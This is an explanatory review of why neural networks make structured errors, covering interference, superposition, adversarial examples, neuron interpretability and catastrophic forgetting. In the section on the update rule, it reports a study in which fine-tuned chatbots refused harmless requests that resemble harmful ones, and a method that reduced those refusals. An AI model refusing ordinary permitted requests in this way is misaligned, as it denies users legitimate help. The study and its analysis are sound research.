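# Interference, confabulation and brittleness as systematic errors of neural networks

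## How neural networks generalise, and what counts as a structured error

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Neural networks sort photographs, translate documents and generate chatbots' replies. Their mistakes are often far from random. A network that learns a new skill may lose a similar old one (interference), a chatbot may cite an article that nobody wrote (confabulation), and a system with high test scores may fail when someone rewords the questions (brittleness). Researchers have traced many of these failures to the same tendencies that let a network handle inputs it was not trained on.

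A neural network is a long formula that takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and combines them using adjustable numbers called weights. It repeats this over several layers to produce an output. The list of numbers at an intermediate layer is the network's representation of the input. Two representations have a high overlap when they point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure of overlap is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) or their cosine, which is the inner product after scaling both lists to length one. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as fur or the past tense, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of representations.

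Training adjusts the weights. For each example a loss function measures how far the output lies from the desired one, and the gradient of the loss lists how much the loss would rise if each weight rose slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Engineers usually compute the gradient on one example or a small batch and repeat the step many times. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples.

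A language model is a network that learns to predict text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is large when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. To write, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

### Generalisation as compression

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) defines generalisation, in both people and programs, as the transfer of knowledge or skill from particular examples to new cases. Examples alone never determine what should happen in a new case. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows this with functions on the whole numbers from 0 to 18. A learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must say where 0 goes.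 About 288 quintillion functions fit those three observations, and they divide equally among the nineteen possible answers. Most people would guess that f(x) = x and answer 0, but the cubic x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, in arithmetic that wraps around at 19, also fits the observations and gives 9.

When several functions fit the data equally well, something besides the data has to decide between them. The oldest candidate is simplicity, which means preferring the function with the shortest description. A well-known weakness of this proposal is that a description's length depends on the language used. Ebtekar and colleagues respond that length should be relative to the information a learner already has. People do show some preference for simplicity. Thalmann and Schulz (2025), reviewing experiments on human generalisation, report that people learn straight-line relationships faster than quadratic ones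 and tend to replace a quadratic curve with a straight line.

It is less obvious why a neural network should also favour simple functions, because nobody programs this bias in. Ebtekar and colleagues take a partial explanation from a proof by Buzaglo and others. In a wide network, a disproportionate share of the possible weight settings computes functions that a much narrower network could also compute. Even a random choice among the settings that fit the data would therefore tend to give a fairly simple function. Researchers don't yet know whether this bias extends to short programs in general, or what it implies for practical training.

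Compression lets us measure simplicity in bits. A model that predicts text can also compress it, using a standard technique called arithmetic coding that encodes a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1024 takes ten. Lowering the usual training loss is therefore equivalent to shortening the compressed text, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) centres on this equivalence.

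Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, used this accounting to separate learning a grammar from memorising strings. They built an artificial language of 60 tokens in six categories of ten, with a grammar that fixes the order of the categories in each six-token string. A model that has learned nothing needs 35.44 bits to encode a string, or log₂ 60 bits for each of the six tokens. A model that has learned the grammar but memorised no training strings needs 20.93 bits. Learning the grammar therefore reduces the encoding of every grammatical string by 14.51 bits, including strings absent from training. Any further reduction on a training string must come from memory of that string.

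Early in training, the number of bits needed to encode familiar and unfamiliar strings fell together towards the grammar's 20.93 bits. The smallest model stayed near that level. The larger ones compressed the familiar strings further, and their predictions for unfamiliar strings got worse. The experimenters trained these tiny models for up to a million steps, far past the point where most engineers would stop, so the late damage may be weak evidence about commercial systems. Measuring memorisation by compression carries over better to those systems. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) also uses this approach, and bits also measure a network's capacity, the amount of information it can store about a body of material.

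Some material follows no rule. A random ten-digit telephone number takes about 33 bits to store, and studying a thousand other numbers does not reduce that, except through regularities such as a shared area code. Addition, by contrast, follows a rule. A table of sums for all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries, but the procedure for adding fits on a few lines. Real subjects combine both kinds of material. English verbs, for example, mostly follow a rule ("jump", "jumped") but sometimes do not ("go", "went"). *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) uses this example to motivate a mathematical model of the mixture.

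In Farné and colleagues' model, a hidden rule determines most of the labels and coin flips determine the rest, which stand for isolated facts. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the coin-flip labels it saw, without being told which examples are which. Nothing in the training data distinguishes a true but isolated fact from a labelling mistake. The simplest learner, a linear classifier, cannot do both tasks. If it recovered the rule perfectly, it would get about half the facts wrong, since the facts are unrelated to the rule. Learners with much more capacity can do better, but capacity alone is not enough. Of two highly flexible learners in the study, one fitted the facts almost perfectly while still applying the rule well, and the other did not manage both. The difference came from how each measures the similarity of inputs. A penalty on large weights, which engineers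 add to stop a learner from fitting noise, could improve how well it applied the rule while erasing facts.

### Generalisation by similarity

Much everyday generalisation involves no explicit rule. Someone who falls ill after eating a particular berry avoids berries that look like it. In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for such cases: the tendency to extend a response from one item to another falls exponentially with the distance between them,

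similarity = e^(−distance)

The value is 1 at distance 0, 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. The distance is psychological, not physical. For example, two musical notes an octave apart are far apart in frequency but close for a listener. Shepard estimated the distances from people's confusions and similarity judgments, by making a map in which items that people treat as similar are near each other.

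Shepard also gave an argument for the shape of the curve. If one berry is poisonous, some region of similar berries is poisonous too, but the eater does not know how large that region is. The less similar another berry is, the larger the region must be to include it. Averaging over the possible sizes gives a curve that drops steeply at first and then flattens, and that is exponential or close to it under a range of assumptions about the sizes.

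The early evidence came from small sets of artificial items: shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals, and colours, the last with pigeons as well as people. *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables, and collected 605,019 human judgments. Some participants rated how similar two pictures were. Others learned that the animal in one picture had a fictitious enzyme and rated how likely the animal in the other was to have it. An exponential curve fitted the data well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after correction for noise in the ratings. This is partly circular, because the distances come from the same judgments that the curve is fitted to. But the mapping method assumes only that similarity falls with distance, not what form the fall takes, so the exponential shape is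 a real finding.

Broad similarity has a price. Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, worked it out for an idealised system that treats two items as alike whenever they lie within a certain range. Let b be the share of all items that falls within range of a typical one. Shown two items and a new probe, the system picks the item nearer to the probe with probability

½ + b − b²

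and when the probe is a copy of one of the two items, it picks the right one with probability

1 − b/2

When the range is tiny, identification is perfect but generalisation is at chance, 50 per cent. When the range covers half of all items, both are at 75 per cent. Widening it further makes both worse. Identification is also harder when there are more items to tell apart. At b = ½, the formula for ten items gives about 20 per cent. The trade-off depends on limited precision, because a system that could compute Shepard's curve exactly, however small the values, could make the curve ever steeper and do both tasks perfectly. Real networks do not appear to avoid the trade-off this way, since Nurisso and colleagues found the same limits in a small trained network, an image classifier and large models that handle both pictures and text.

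### The update rule

For networks, similarity enters through the arithmetic of training. Take a network with a single output f(x) and a desired output y, and use half the squared difference as the loss. One step of gradient descent on example x changes the weights by

η × (y − f(x)) × g(x)

where g(x) lists how much the output at x would move if each weight rose slightly. The same weights also produce the output at every other input x′. To a first approximation, that output moves by the inner product of g(x′) with the change in the weights:

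change at x′ ≈ η × K(x′, x) × error at x

with K(x′, x) the inner product of g(x′) and g(x), and the error equal to y − f(x). K measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs, in the sense of how far their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.

A network with two weights and no hidden layers illustrates the rule. Its output is the inner product of the weights with the input's representation, so K is the overlap of two representations. The target output is 1 if an animal flies and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at zero and the learning rate is 0.5. The network trains once on "sparrow", with an error of 1, and then once on "penguin".

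| Animal | Representation | Correct answer | K with sparrow | Output after sparrow | Output after penguin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Robin | (0.96, 0.28) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Penguin | (0.8, 0.6) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Trout | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.12 |

After one lesson on sparrows, the network's output for robins, which it has not been trained on, has moved almost as far towards the right answer as its output for sparrows. This is useful generalisation. The same lesson moves the output for penguins 0.40 in the wrong direction and leaves the output for trout unchanged, because trout have no overlap with sparrows. The lesson on penguins then starts from an error of −0.40. It halves that error but also lowers the output for sparrows by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.16, and for robins by slightly more. Further training can get both sparrows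 and penguins exactly right, with weights of 1 and −1.33. The outputs for robins and trout are then 0.59 and −1.33, so part of the error has moved to animals outside the training set.

In a deep network, the rule is an approximation that holds for small steps, and K can change as training alters the representations. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), K stays nearly fixed only in very wide networks with small learning rates and suitable starting weights. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, relies on a weaker condition, that the ranking of inputs by how much a training example affects them stays roughly stable. In a network learning to read handwritten digits, this ranking settled after about 30 passes through the data. One exaggerated training step on a "4" made the network more inclined to answer "4" when shown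 a "9", and hardly changed its answers for a "0". The effect built up during training and faded as the network approached its final state, so overlap predicts temporary confusion better than permanent confusion.

This rule connects compression with similarity. When many examples follow one pattern, a training step on any of them tends to improve predictions on the others, so the network learns the pattern quickly. Training on other examples doesn't help it learn an arbitrary fact in this way. Ren uses this influence between examples to explain why networks learn simple, regular mappings faster than irregular ones.

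Language models obey a version of the same rule, with one output for each possible token and an extra factor that keeps the probabilities adding up to one. Ren and Sutherland (2024) worked out this version in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, applied it to chatbots' refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. They fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests, with refusals as the desired answer to the harmful ones. The two larger models learned to refuse more than 90 per cent of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless look-alikes rose above 20 per cent. K between the harmful requests and the look-alikes was high throughout training. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing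 even a question about how hurricanes form briefly reached around 10 per cent. Ren and Sutherland suggest, as a hypothesis, that similar spill-over may strengthen some false statements during fine-tuning.

### Five kinds of error

Interference is damage that one learned item or skill does to another because the two share representations or weights. An example is a Spanish speaker who learns Portuguese and starts using Portuguese words when speaking Spanish. The sparrow in the table is another. The corresponding benefit, when earlier learning makes a new task easier, is called transfer.

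In distorted recall, a system alters something it learned towards what is common or typical. For example, a person who met a Ms Smyth may later address a letter to Ms Smith, remembering most of the name but replacing the unusual y with the more common i.

A hallucination is a fluent false statement that a model presents as fact. Farné and colleagues give the example of a reference to a non-existent paper by Mei, Montanari and Nguyen. Ilievski and colleagues class hallucinations as overgeneralisation and compare them with human stereotyping. This classification fits the invented paper, which has the form of thousands of real references, but it does not yet show a cause. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

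Confabulation is hallucination that fills a gap in memory or self-knowledge with plausible content. A chatbot confabulates if a user asks why it recommended a restaurant and it cites reviews it never consulted. Hallucination and distorted recall overlap, since the first term describes an output and the second describes how an output came about. For example, a model that confidently prints "Smith" for "Smyth" has both hallucinated and recalled the name in distorted form.

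Brittleness is a loss of performance after a change that should not matter to the task. Thalmann and Schulz mention networks that may recognise cows by the green background in the usual photographs. Such a network would do well on ordinary test pictures but fail on a cow on a beach. Thalmann and Schulz conclude that people and networks both generalise by rules as well as by similarity, although how far networks use rules is disputed.

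### Three tests of a structured error

A structured error is one whose location or content follows from what the system learned and how it stores that information. Almost any mistake seems explainable afterwards, so the label is of little use unless it supports predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The location test is whether a theory can predict where errors will occur. For example, overlap with the sparrow predicts errors about the penguin but not about the trout, before anyone looks at the outputs. To pass, a prediction has to be more accurate than the obvious guess that a system will do badly on difficult questions. It also helps if the prediction holds for other networks. There is some reason to hope it will, because *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reports that networks with different tasks and training data often learn similar representations. The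 similarity between networks and brains is more controversial, so a match between human and machine errors needs separate evidence.

An error passes the content test if we can predict what the wrong answer will be. This is harder than the location test, and an error can pass that test but fail this one. A model trained on a telephone number only once will probably get it wrong, but no theory of generalisation will predict the wrong digits, except perhaps a common area code. When people replace a quadratic curve with a straight line, their errors pass both tests. The errors are largest where the curve is furthest from the line, and we can read the wrong answers off the line.

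The intervention test is to change the supposed cause and see whether the errors change. Without it, similarity might merely accompany the real cause. The refusal study of Lu and colleagues is a good example because it covers all three questions. K identified which harmless requests were at risk, and the error was known in advance to be a refusal, since that was the only response to harmful requests the models had learned. Before any training on refusals, the researchers added a stage that pushed the representations of harmful requests and their look-alikes apart. The models then refused fewer harmless requests and still refused the harmful ones. This evidence is good but has limitations. The added stage used 250 look-alike requests from XSTest, which was also one of the five benchmarks for unnecessary refusals, so the results on the other four are stronger evidence. The stage also gave the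 models practice at telling the two kinds of request apart, and some of the improvement may have come from changes in the representations that K does not capture.

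## Overlapping features inside a single network

Sparrows and penguins overlap in a network because they have a lot in common. Unrelated features can also overlap, because there are more of them than the network has dimensions. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another. But the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. A network that allows small overlaps can therefore encode many more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

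The standard demonstration is *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which trained small networks to compress a list of feature strengths into fewer numbers and then restore it. Each feature i has a direction φ_i in the compressed space. The compressed representation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. To restore feature i, the network takes the inner product of this sum with φ_i, adds an adjustable constant, and replaces any negative result with zero (an operation called a ReLU).

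The outcome depended on how often the features were active. In one experiment, a network had only two dimensions to represent five features of unequal importance. When the features were usually active, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon.

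Overlapping features interfere less often when each is rarely active. Suppose each of five features is active 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others. A network that stores only two of them will miss at least one active feature on 14 per cent of inputs. If it stores all five, two or more will be active together, and so interfere, on only 2.3 per cent. If each feature is active half the time, interference occurs on 81 per cent of inputs and damages the important features along with the unimportant ones.

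### Five features in two dimensions

Take five equally important features whose directions have length one and point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours are 72° apart and overlap by cos 72° = 0.31. The other pairs are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. A feature's allocated capacity is the share of a dimension that it has to itself:

C_i = (φ_i·φ_i)² / Σ_j (φ_i·φ_j)²

The sum runs over all the features, including i. Allocated capacity is a geometric quantity, unlike capacity in bits. A feature that overlaps with nothing has an allocated capacity of 1. In the pentagon, each feature has 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 0.4, so the five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to study forgetting over successive tasks. It points out that when a feature's capacity is below 1, a simple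 inner product can't recover the feature without noise from the others.

When feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, the inner products are 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two. The ReLU removes the negative values. Without the ReLU, as Elhage and colleagues explain, storing more features than dimensions would never be worthwhile. The false signal of 0.31 in the two neighbours remains, but a threshold can remove that too. If the network multiplies every inner product by 1.45 and subtracts 0.45 before the ReLU, feature 1 comes out at 1 and the others at 0. Training produced a similar solution, with longer directions and a negative constant. However, the threshold also shrinks weak signals, so a lone feature at strength 0.5 comes out at 0.28.

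The threshold works much less well when two features are active together.

| Feature | Inner product, 1 active | After threshold | Inner product, 1 and 3 active | After threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the output contains only feature 2, which is absent from the input. This error would pass both the location test and the content test, because the geometry determines which pairs cause errors and which false feature appears. Features 1 and 2 together produce no false feature, but both are too strong in the output, at 1.45.

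The training data influence which features interfere. Elhage and colleagues found that networks tend to put features that occur together at right angles, so that they don't interfere, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. If there is no room for right angles, networks put features that occur together side by side.

### Processing several items at once

Overlap is most costly when a network has to keep several items apart, such as the objects in a crowded photograph. Nurisso and colleagues extended their formulas from two items to any number n. If the probe is a copy of one of the items, and b is again the share of all items within range of a typical one, their idealised system picks the right one with probability

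(1 − (1 − b)ⁿ) / (nb)

For large n this is about 1/(nb), so doubling the number of items halves the accuracy. A second formula measures generalisation as the probability of picking the item nearest to a new probe. The table compares a narrow range with a broad one.

| Items shown | Share within range (b) | Finds the exact copy | Finds the nearest item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 95% | 59% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
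| 10 | 0.1 | 65% | 54% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20% | 23% |

The broad range helps generalisation with two items, but with ten it is worse at both tasks. Nurisso and colleagues suggest that large models that handle pictures have trouble with many objects at once because training for generalisation has given them broad similarity. They also say the ReLU may be one source of a limited range, since it sets negative similarities to zero and so discards the differences between distant items.

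### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Superposition may explain why these attacks work, because an attacker can activate features in combinations that ordinary data never produce, and many small overlaps can then add up. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others. Raising one of the others by 0.05 changes the feature's readout by only 0.005, but raising all 100 by that amount changes it by 0.5. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed and closely followed the number of features per dimension.

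Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the most efficient attack on a simple network that sorts inputs into classes. In their network each class has a direction, and the input numbers that count as evidence for class i push the representation along φ_i. To shift the answer from class j to class k, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

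φ_i · (φ_k − φ_j)

In the pentagon, an attack that shifts the answer from class 1 to class 2 would lower the evidence for class 1 by 0.69 units and raise the evidence for class 2 by the same amount. It would also raise the evidence for class 3 and lower the evidence for class 5 by 1.12 units each, so the largest changes would be to unrelated classes. Without overlap, only the evidence for classes 1 and 2 would change. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that such changes to unrelated classes are why adversarial alterations to photographs look like noise.

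Stevinson and colleagues compared the attacks predicted by the formula with those found by a standard gradient-based algorithm that does not use the theory. The cosine between the predicted and actual alterations was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about zero for random alterations. The theory also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. The share of attacks that carried over rose from 5 to 98 per cent as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike. Successful attacks also showed the predicted structure in image classifiers with a deliberately narrow layer before the output.

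Ilyas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2019. They argued that photographs contain faint patterns that help to predict the right answer, but that people don't notice and a slight alteration can reverse. A network that relies on those patterns is easy to fool. In their best-known experiment, which Gorton and Lewis describe, they altered pictures to make a network give a particular wrong answer, labelled each picture with that answer, and trained a new network on the results. The new network classified ordinary pictures correctly, so the alterations must have contained information about the classes. If this account is right, extra dimensions would not fix the problem, because the patterns are in the data.

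Gorton and Lewis reply that superposition predicts the same result. If an attack works by activating combinations of useful features, a network that trains on the alterations will learn something true about those features. The experiment is therefore consistent with both accounts. The artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues is better at distinguishing them. In its basic version, every number in the input is independent evidence for exactly one class, and the experimenters could recompute the true class after any alteration. The task contained no fragile patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues describe, but the attacks still succeeded. Superposition is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues do not consider superposition necessary for vulnerability, and present their account as an addition to the earlier one.

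It is harder to establish how much superposition matters in ordinary classifiers. Gorton and Lewis could apply the intervention test in both directions in toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. When they made features rarer, superposition increased and so did vulnerability to adversarial examples, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Training the networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. It also made them more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the overlaps seems to matter as well as the amount.

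Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared ordinary versions with versions trained to resist attacks. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to rebuild a representation from a small number of active features. The resistant versions' representations were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But training against attacks should also teach a network to ignore fragile patterns, and encoding fewer patterns might by itself make its representations easier to rebuild, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

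### Whether neurons mix unrelated concepts

Much of the early evidence for superposition in real networks came from individual neurons, the units that each compute one number in a layer's representation. Some neurons appeared to respond to several unrelated things, as one would expect if a network had to fit many features into few units. The most famous example, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

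In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find some of the original examples. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape common to both. In another well-known case, InceptionV1 seemed to spread a car feature over several unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now finds that no later neuron recovers it.

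Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with standard improvements to its design, keeping its size and training data the same. In the improved version, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these did not combine unrelated things. This result contradicts what superposition would predict for a network with too few neurons for its features.

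Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, and that roughly another 7 per cent have two related jobs. These figures come from a preliminary audit and depend on how one treats weak activations and what counts as a single job. *Media Monitor* also reports objections from Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of leading models' inner workings.

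Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output: it promotes the word "John" in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This leaves open how often a neuron contributes one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another. They also found that changing a model's answer about a fact usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

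*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, measured how much a model depends on weak activations, where stray signals from overlapping features might be expected. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues could also describe most neurons briefly, although they accept that some mix unrelated concepts. Lewis, a co-author, had argued the year before that superposition explains adversarial examples.

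Their sparsity result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Explaining a single prediction may therefore get harder as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. The count does not show whether those neurons mix concepts.

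Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network even if its neurons have none. Most current language models are transformers, in which blocks of neurons read from and write to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and overlap everywhere would create too much noise. Some overlap is unavoidable at the output, whatever happens in the neurons. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B uses a 4,096-dimensional representation to choose among more than 128,000 tokens. The directions for those tokens cannot all be at right angles.

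*Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) also challenges the assumption that features are directions at all. Hewitt trained a single list of numbers that steered a language model towards any of four tasks, depending on what multiple of it was added to the model's representation. Two other lists each steered the model towards a different task, but their sum steered it towards an unrelated one. In such cases the cosine between two directions would be a poor guide to whether they interfere.

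If most neurons are clean, the most doubtful part of the account is the claim that unrelated features damage one another inside real networks. The explanation of adversarial examples would then have to rely more on overlap in the residual stream and at the output, or on fragile patterns in the data. Damage between related things would remain. A neuron that many kinds of car share is clean by Cammarata's standard, but if training on one kind changes the neuron's weights, the network's answers about the others can still change. The quantity K from the update rule measures this sharing directly, without assuming that features are directions or that neurons mix them.

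## Why learning a new skill damages similar old ones

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small neural network to add one to single-digit numbers, and then to add two. As the network learned the new sums, it forgot the old ones. Schoolchildren do not forget how to add one when they learn to add two, so McCloskey and Cohen called the effect catastrophic interference. Engineers now usually call it catastrophic forgetting. It is still a problem in language models, where fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model worse at things it did well before.

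The immediate cause is that the loss in the second round of training covers only the new examples. Each step changes the weights to fit those examples, and nothing preserves the old answers. This does not explain why some old skills are badly damaged while others survive.

### Interference between two examples

A linear model with two examples already shows most of the pattern. Let a and b be two inputs of length one with overlap ρ. The weights start at zero, and the model learns to answer 1 for a, which makes its weights equal to a. Because of the overlap, its answer for b is now ρ. If the right answer for b is y, the error is y − ρ, and gradient descent removes it by adding (y − ρ) × b to the weights. This changes the answer for a by

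ρ(y − ρ)

Under the same update rule, learning a second example changes the model's answer to the first by the overlap, ρ, times the error, y − ρ, where y is the correct answer to the second. For the sparrow and the penguin, ρ is 0.8 and y is 0. If the model learns sparrows perfectly and then penguins perfectly, its answer for sparrows falls from 1 to 0.36.

The damage therefore depends on the right answers as well as on the overlap. If y happens to equal ρ, the model's guess about b is already right and no damage occurs. In many real problems, similar inputs have similar answers, but not perfectly so. As an illustration, suppose that y = ρ³, so that the answers agree for identical inputs and drift apart faster than the inputs do. The answer for a then falls by

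ρ² − ρ⁴

The damage is 0 for unrelated inputs, 0.19 at ρ = 0.5, 0.25 at ρ = 0.71, 0.15 at ρ = 0.9 and 0 again for identical inputs. It is greatest at intermediate overlap because the new lesson barely changes the old answer when the overlap is small, and requires little correction when the overlap is nearly complete.

The hump comes from the assumption about y. If the right answer for b is always 0, the damage is ρ², which keeps growing as the inputs become more alike.

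### People and networks on the same task

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference* (2025), Holton, Braun and colleagues gave people and networks the same pair of tasks. Participants saw a picture of a fictional plant and turned a dial to show where on a circular planet it grew in summer, and then where it grew in winter. They usually saw the right position after each answer. Task A had six plants. Participants had to memorise the summer positions, which followed no pattern, but they could work out the winter ones from a rule, because each lay at a fixed angle from the plant's summer position, such as 120° clockwise. The experimenters never revealed one plant's winter position, so only someone who had learned the rule could place it.

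After 120 trials of task A, task B began with six new plants, but nobody told the participants that the task had changed. In the Same group (103 people), the angle between summer and winter stayed the same. It shifted by 30° in the Near group (101 people) and by 180° in the Far group (101 people). After another 120 trials, everyone returned to task A's plants, now without feedback on the winter positions. Holton and colleagues measured interference as the probability that someone used task B's angle for task A's plants.

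Each participant had a matched network that trained on the same plants in the same order. The networks were linear, with two layers of weights. The inputs for different plants did not overlap, so any overlap in how a network represented them had to develop in the layer between input and output.

When task B began, the Same networks lost no accuracy, the Near networks lost a little and the Far networks lost the most. On the return to task A, the Near networks did worse than the Far networks. They applied task B's angle to the old plants, while the Far networks went back to the correct one. This happened because the Near networks had represented the new plants in the same two-dimensional plane as the old ones, with an angle of 0° between the planes for the two tasks. The Far networks had built a second plane at 90° to the first, which took longer but left the first unchanged.

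People showed the same pattern less sharply. The Near group did better than the Far group at the start of task B, but used task B's rule more often when they returned to task A. The difference in interference was about half a standard deviation in each of two separate samples. This comparison excludes the 28 people in these groups who never learned task B's rule. The measure of interference is how often people used the wrong rule, not the size of their errors, and a Near participant who used the wrong rule was off by only 30°. The errors still pass the content test, because the wrong answer is the one that task B's rule gives.

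The average for the Near group combines two kinds of learner. Of the 80 people in the analysis, 38 (47.5 per cent) applied task B's rule to task A's plants, and Holton and colleagues call them lumpers. The other 42, the splitters, returned to the original rule. The table converts the accuracy scores into average errors in degrees, and random guessing would give 90°.

| Measure | Lumpers | Splitters |
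|---|---|---|
| Increase in winter error when task B began | 11° | 38° |
| Error on the plant whose winter position was never revealed | 34° | 56° |
| Error on summer positions in task A | 72° | 59° |
| Plants correctly assigned to the first or second half of the study | 75.5% | 90.2% |

Lumpers did better wherever the rule could help, and worse at remembering individual plants. Greater attention alone can't explain this, because they would then have done better on the summer positions too.

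Holton and colleagues produced similar differences in networks by changing the size of the starting weights. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) explains that large starting weights already scatter the inputs over many dimensions, so training mostly adjusts the output weights. Researchers call this lazy learning. With small starting weights, a network has to build representations that fit the structure of the task, which they call rich learning. Rich networks in the Near condition always used the wrong rule at the end, while lazy ones did so about 20 per cent of the time. But on the plant with the hidden winter position, the rich networks' average error was 11°, compared with 74° for the lazy ones.

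Nothing in the brain is known to correspond to the size of a network's starting weights, and Holton and colleagues made no brain recordings. They also don't know whether a lumper in this task would be a lumper in another. Korte, Adriano and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning*, used the same task to study when it helps to keep skills apart by design. They compared a single recurrent network (one that feeds its own earlier state back in) with a network that sent the plants of each task to a separate module. In the lazy regime, the two performed about equally well. In the rich regime, the modules made a difference, and their representations overlapped for similar tasks and separated for dissimilar ones.

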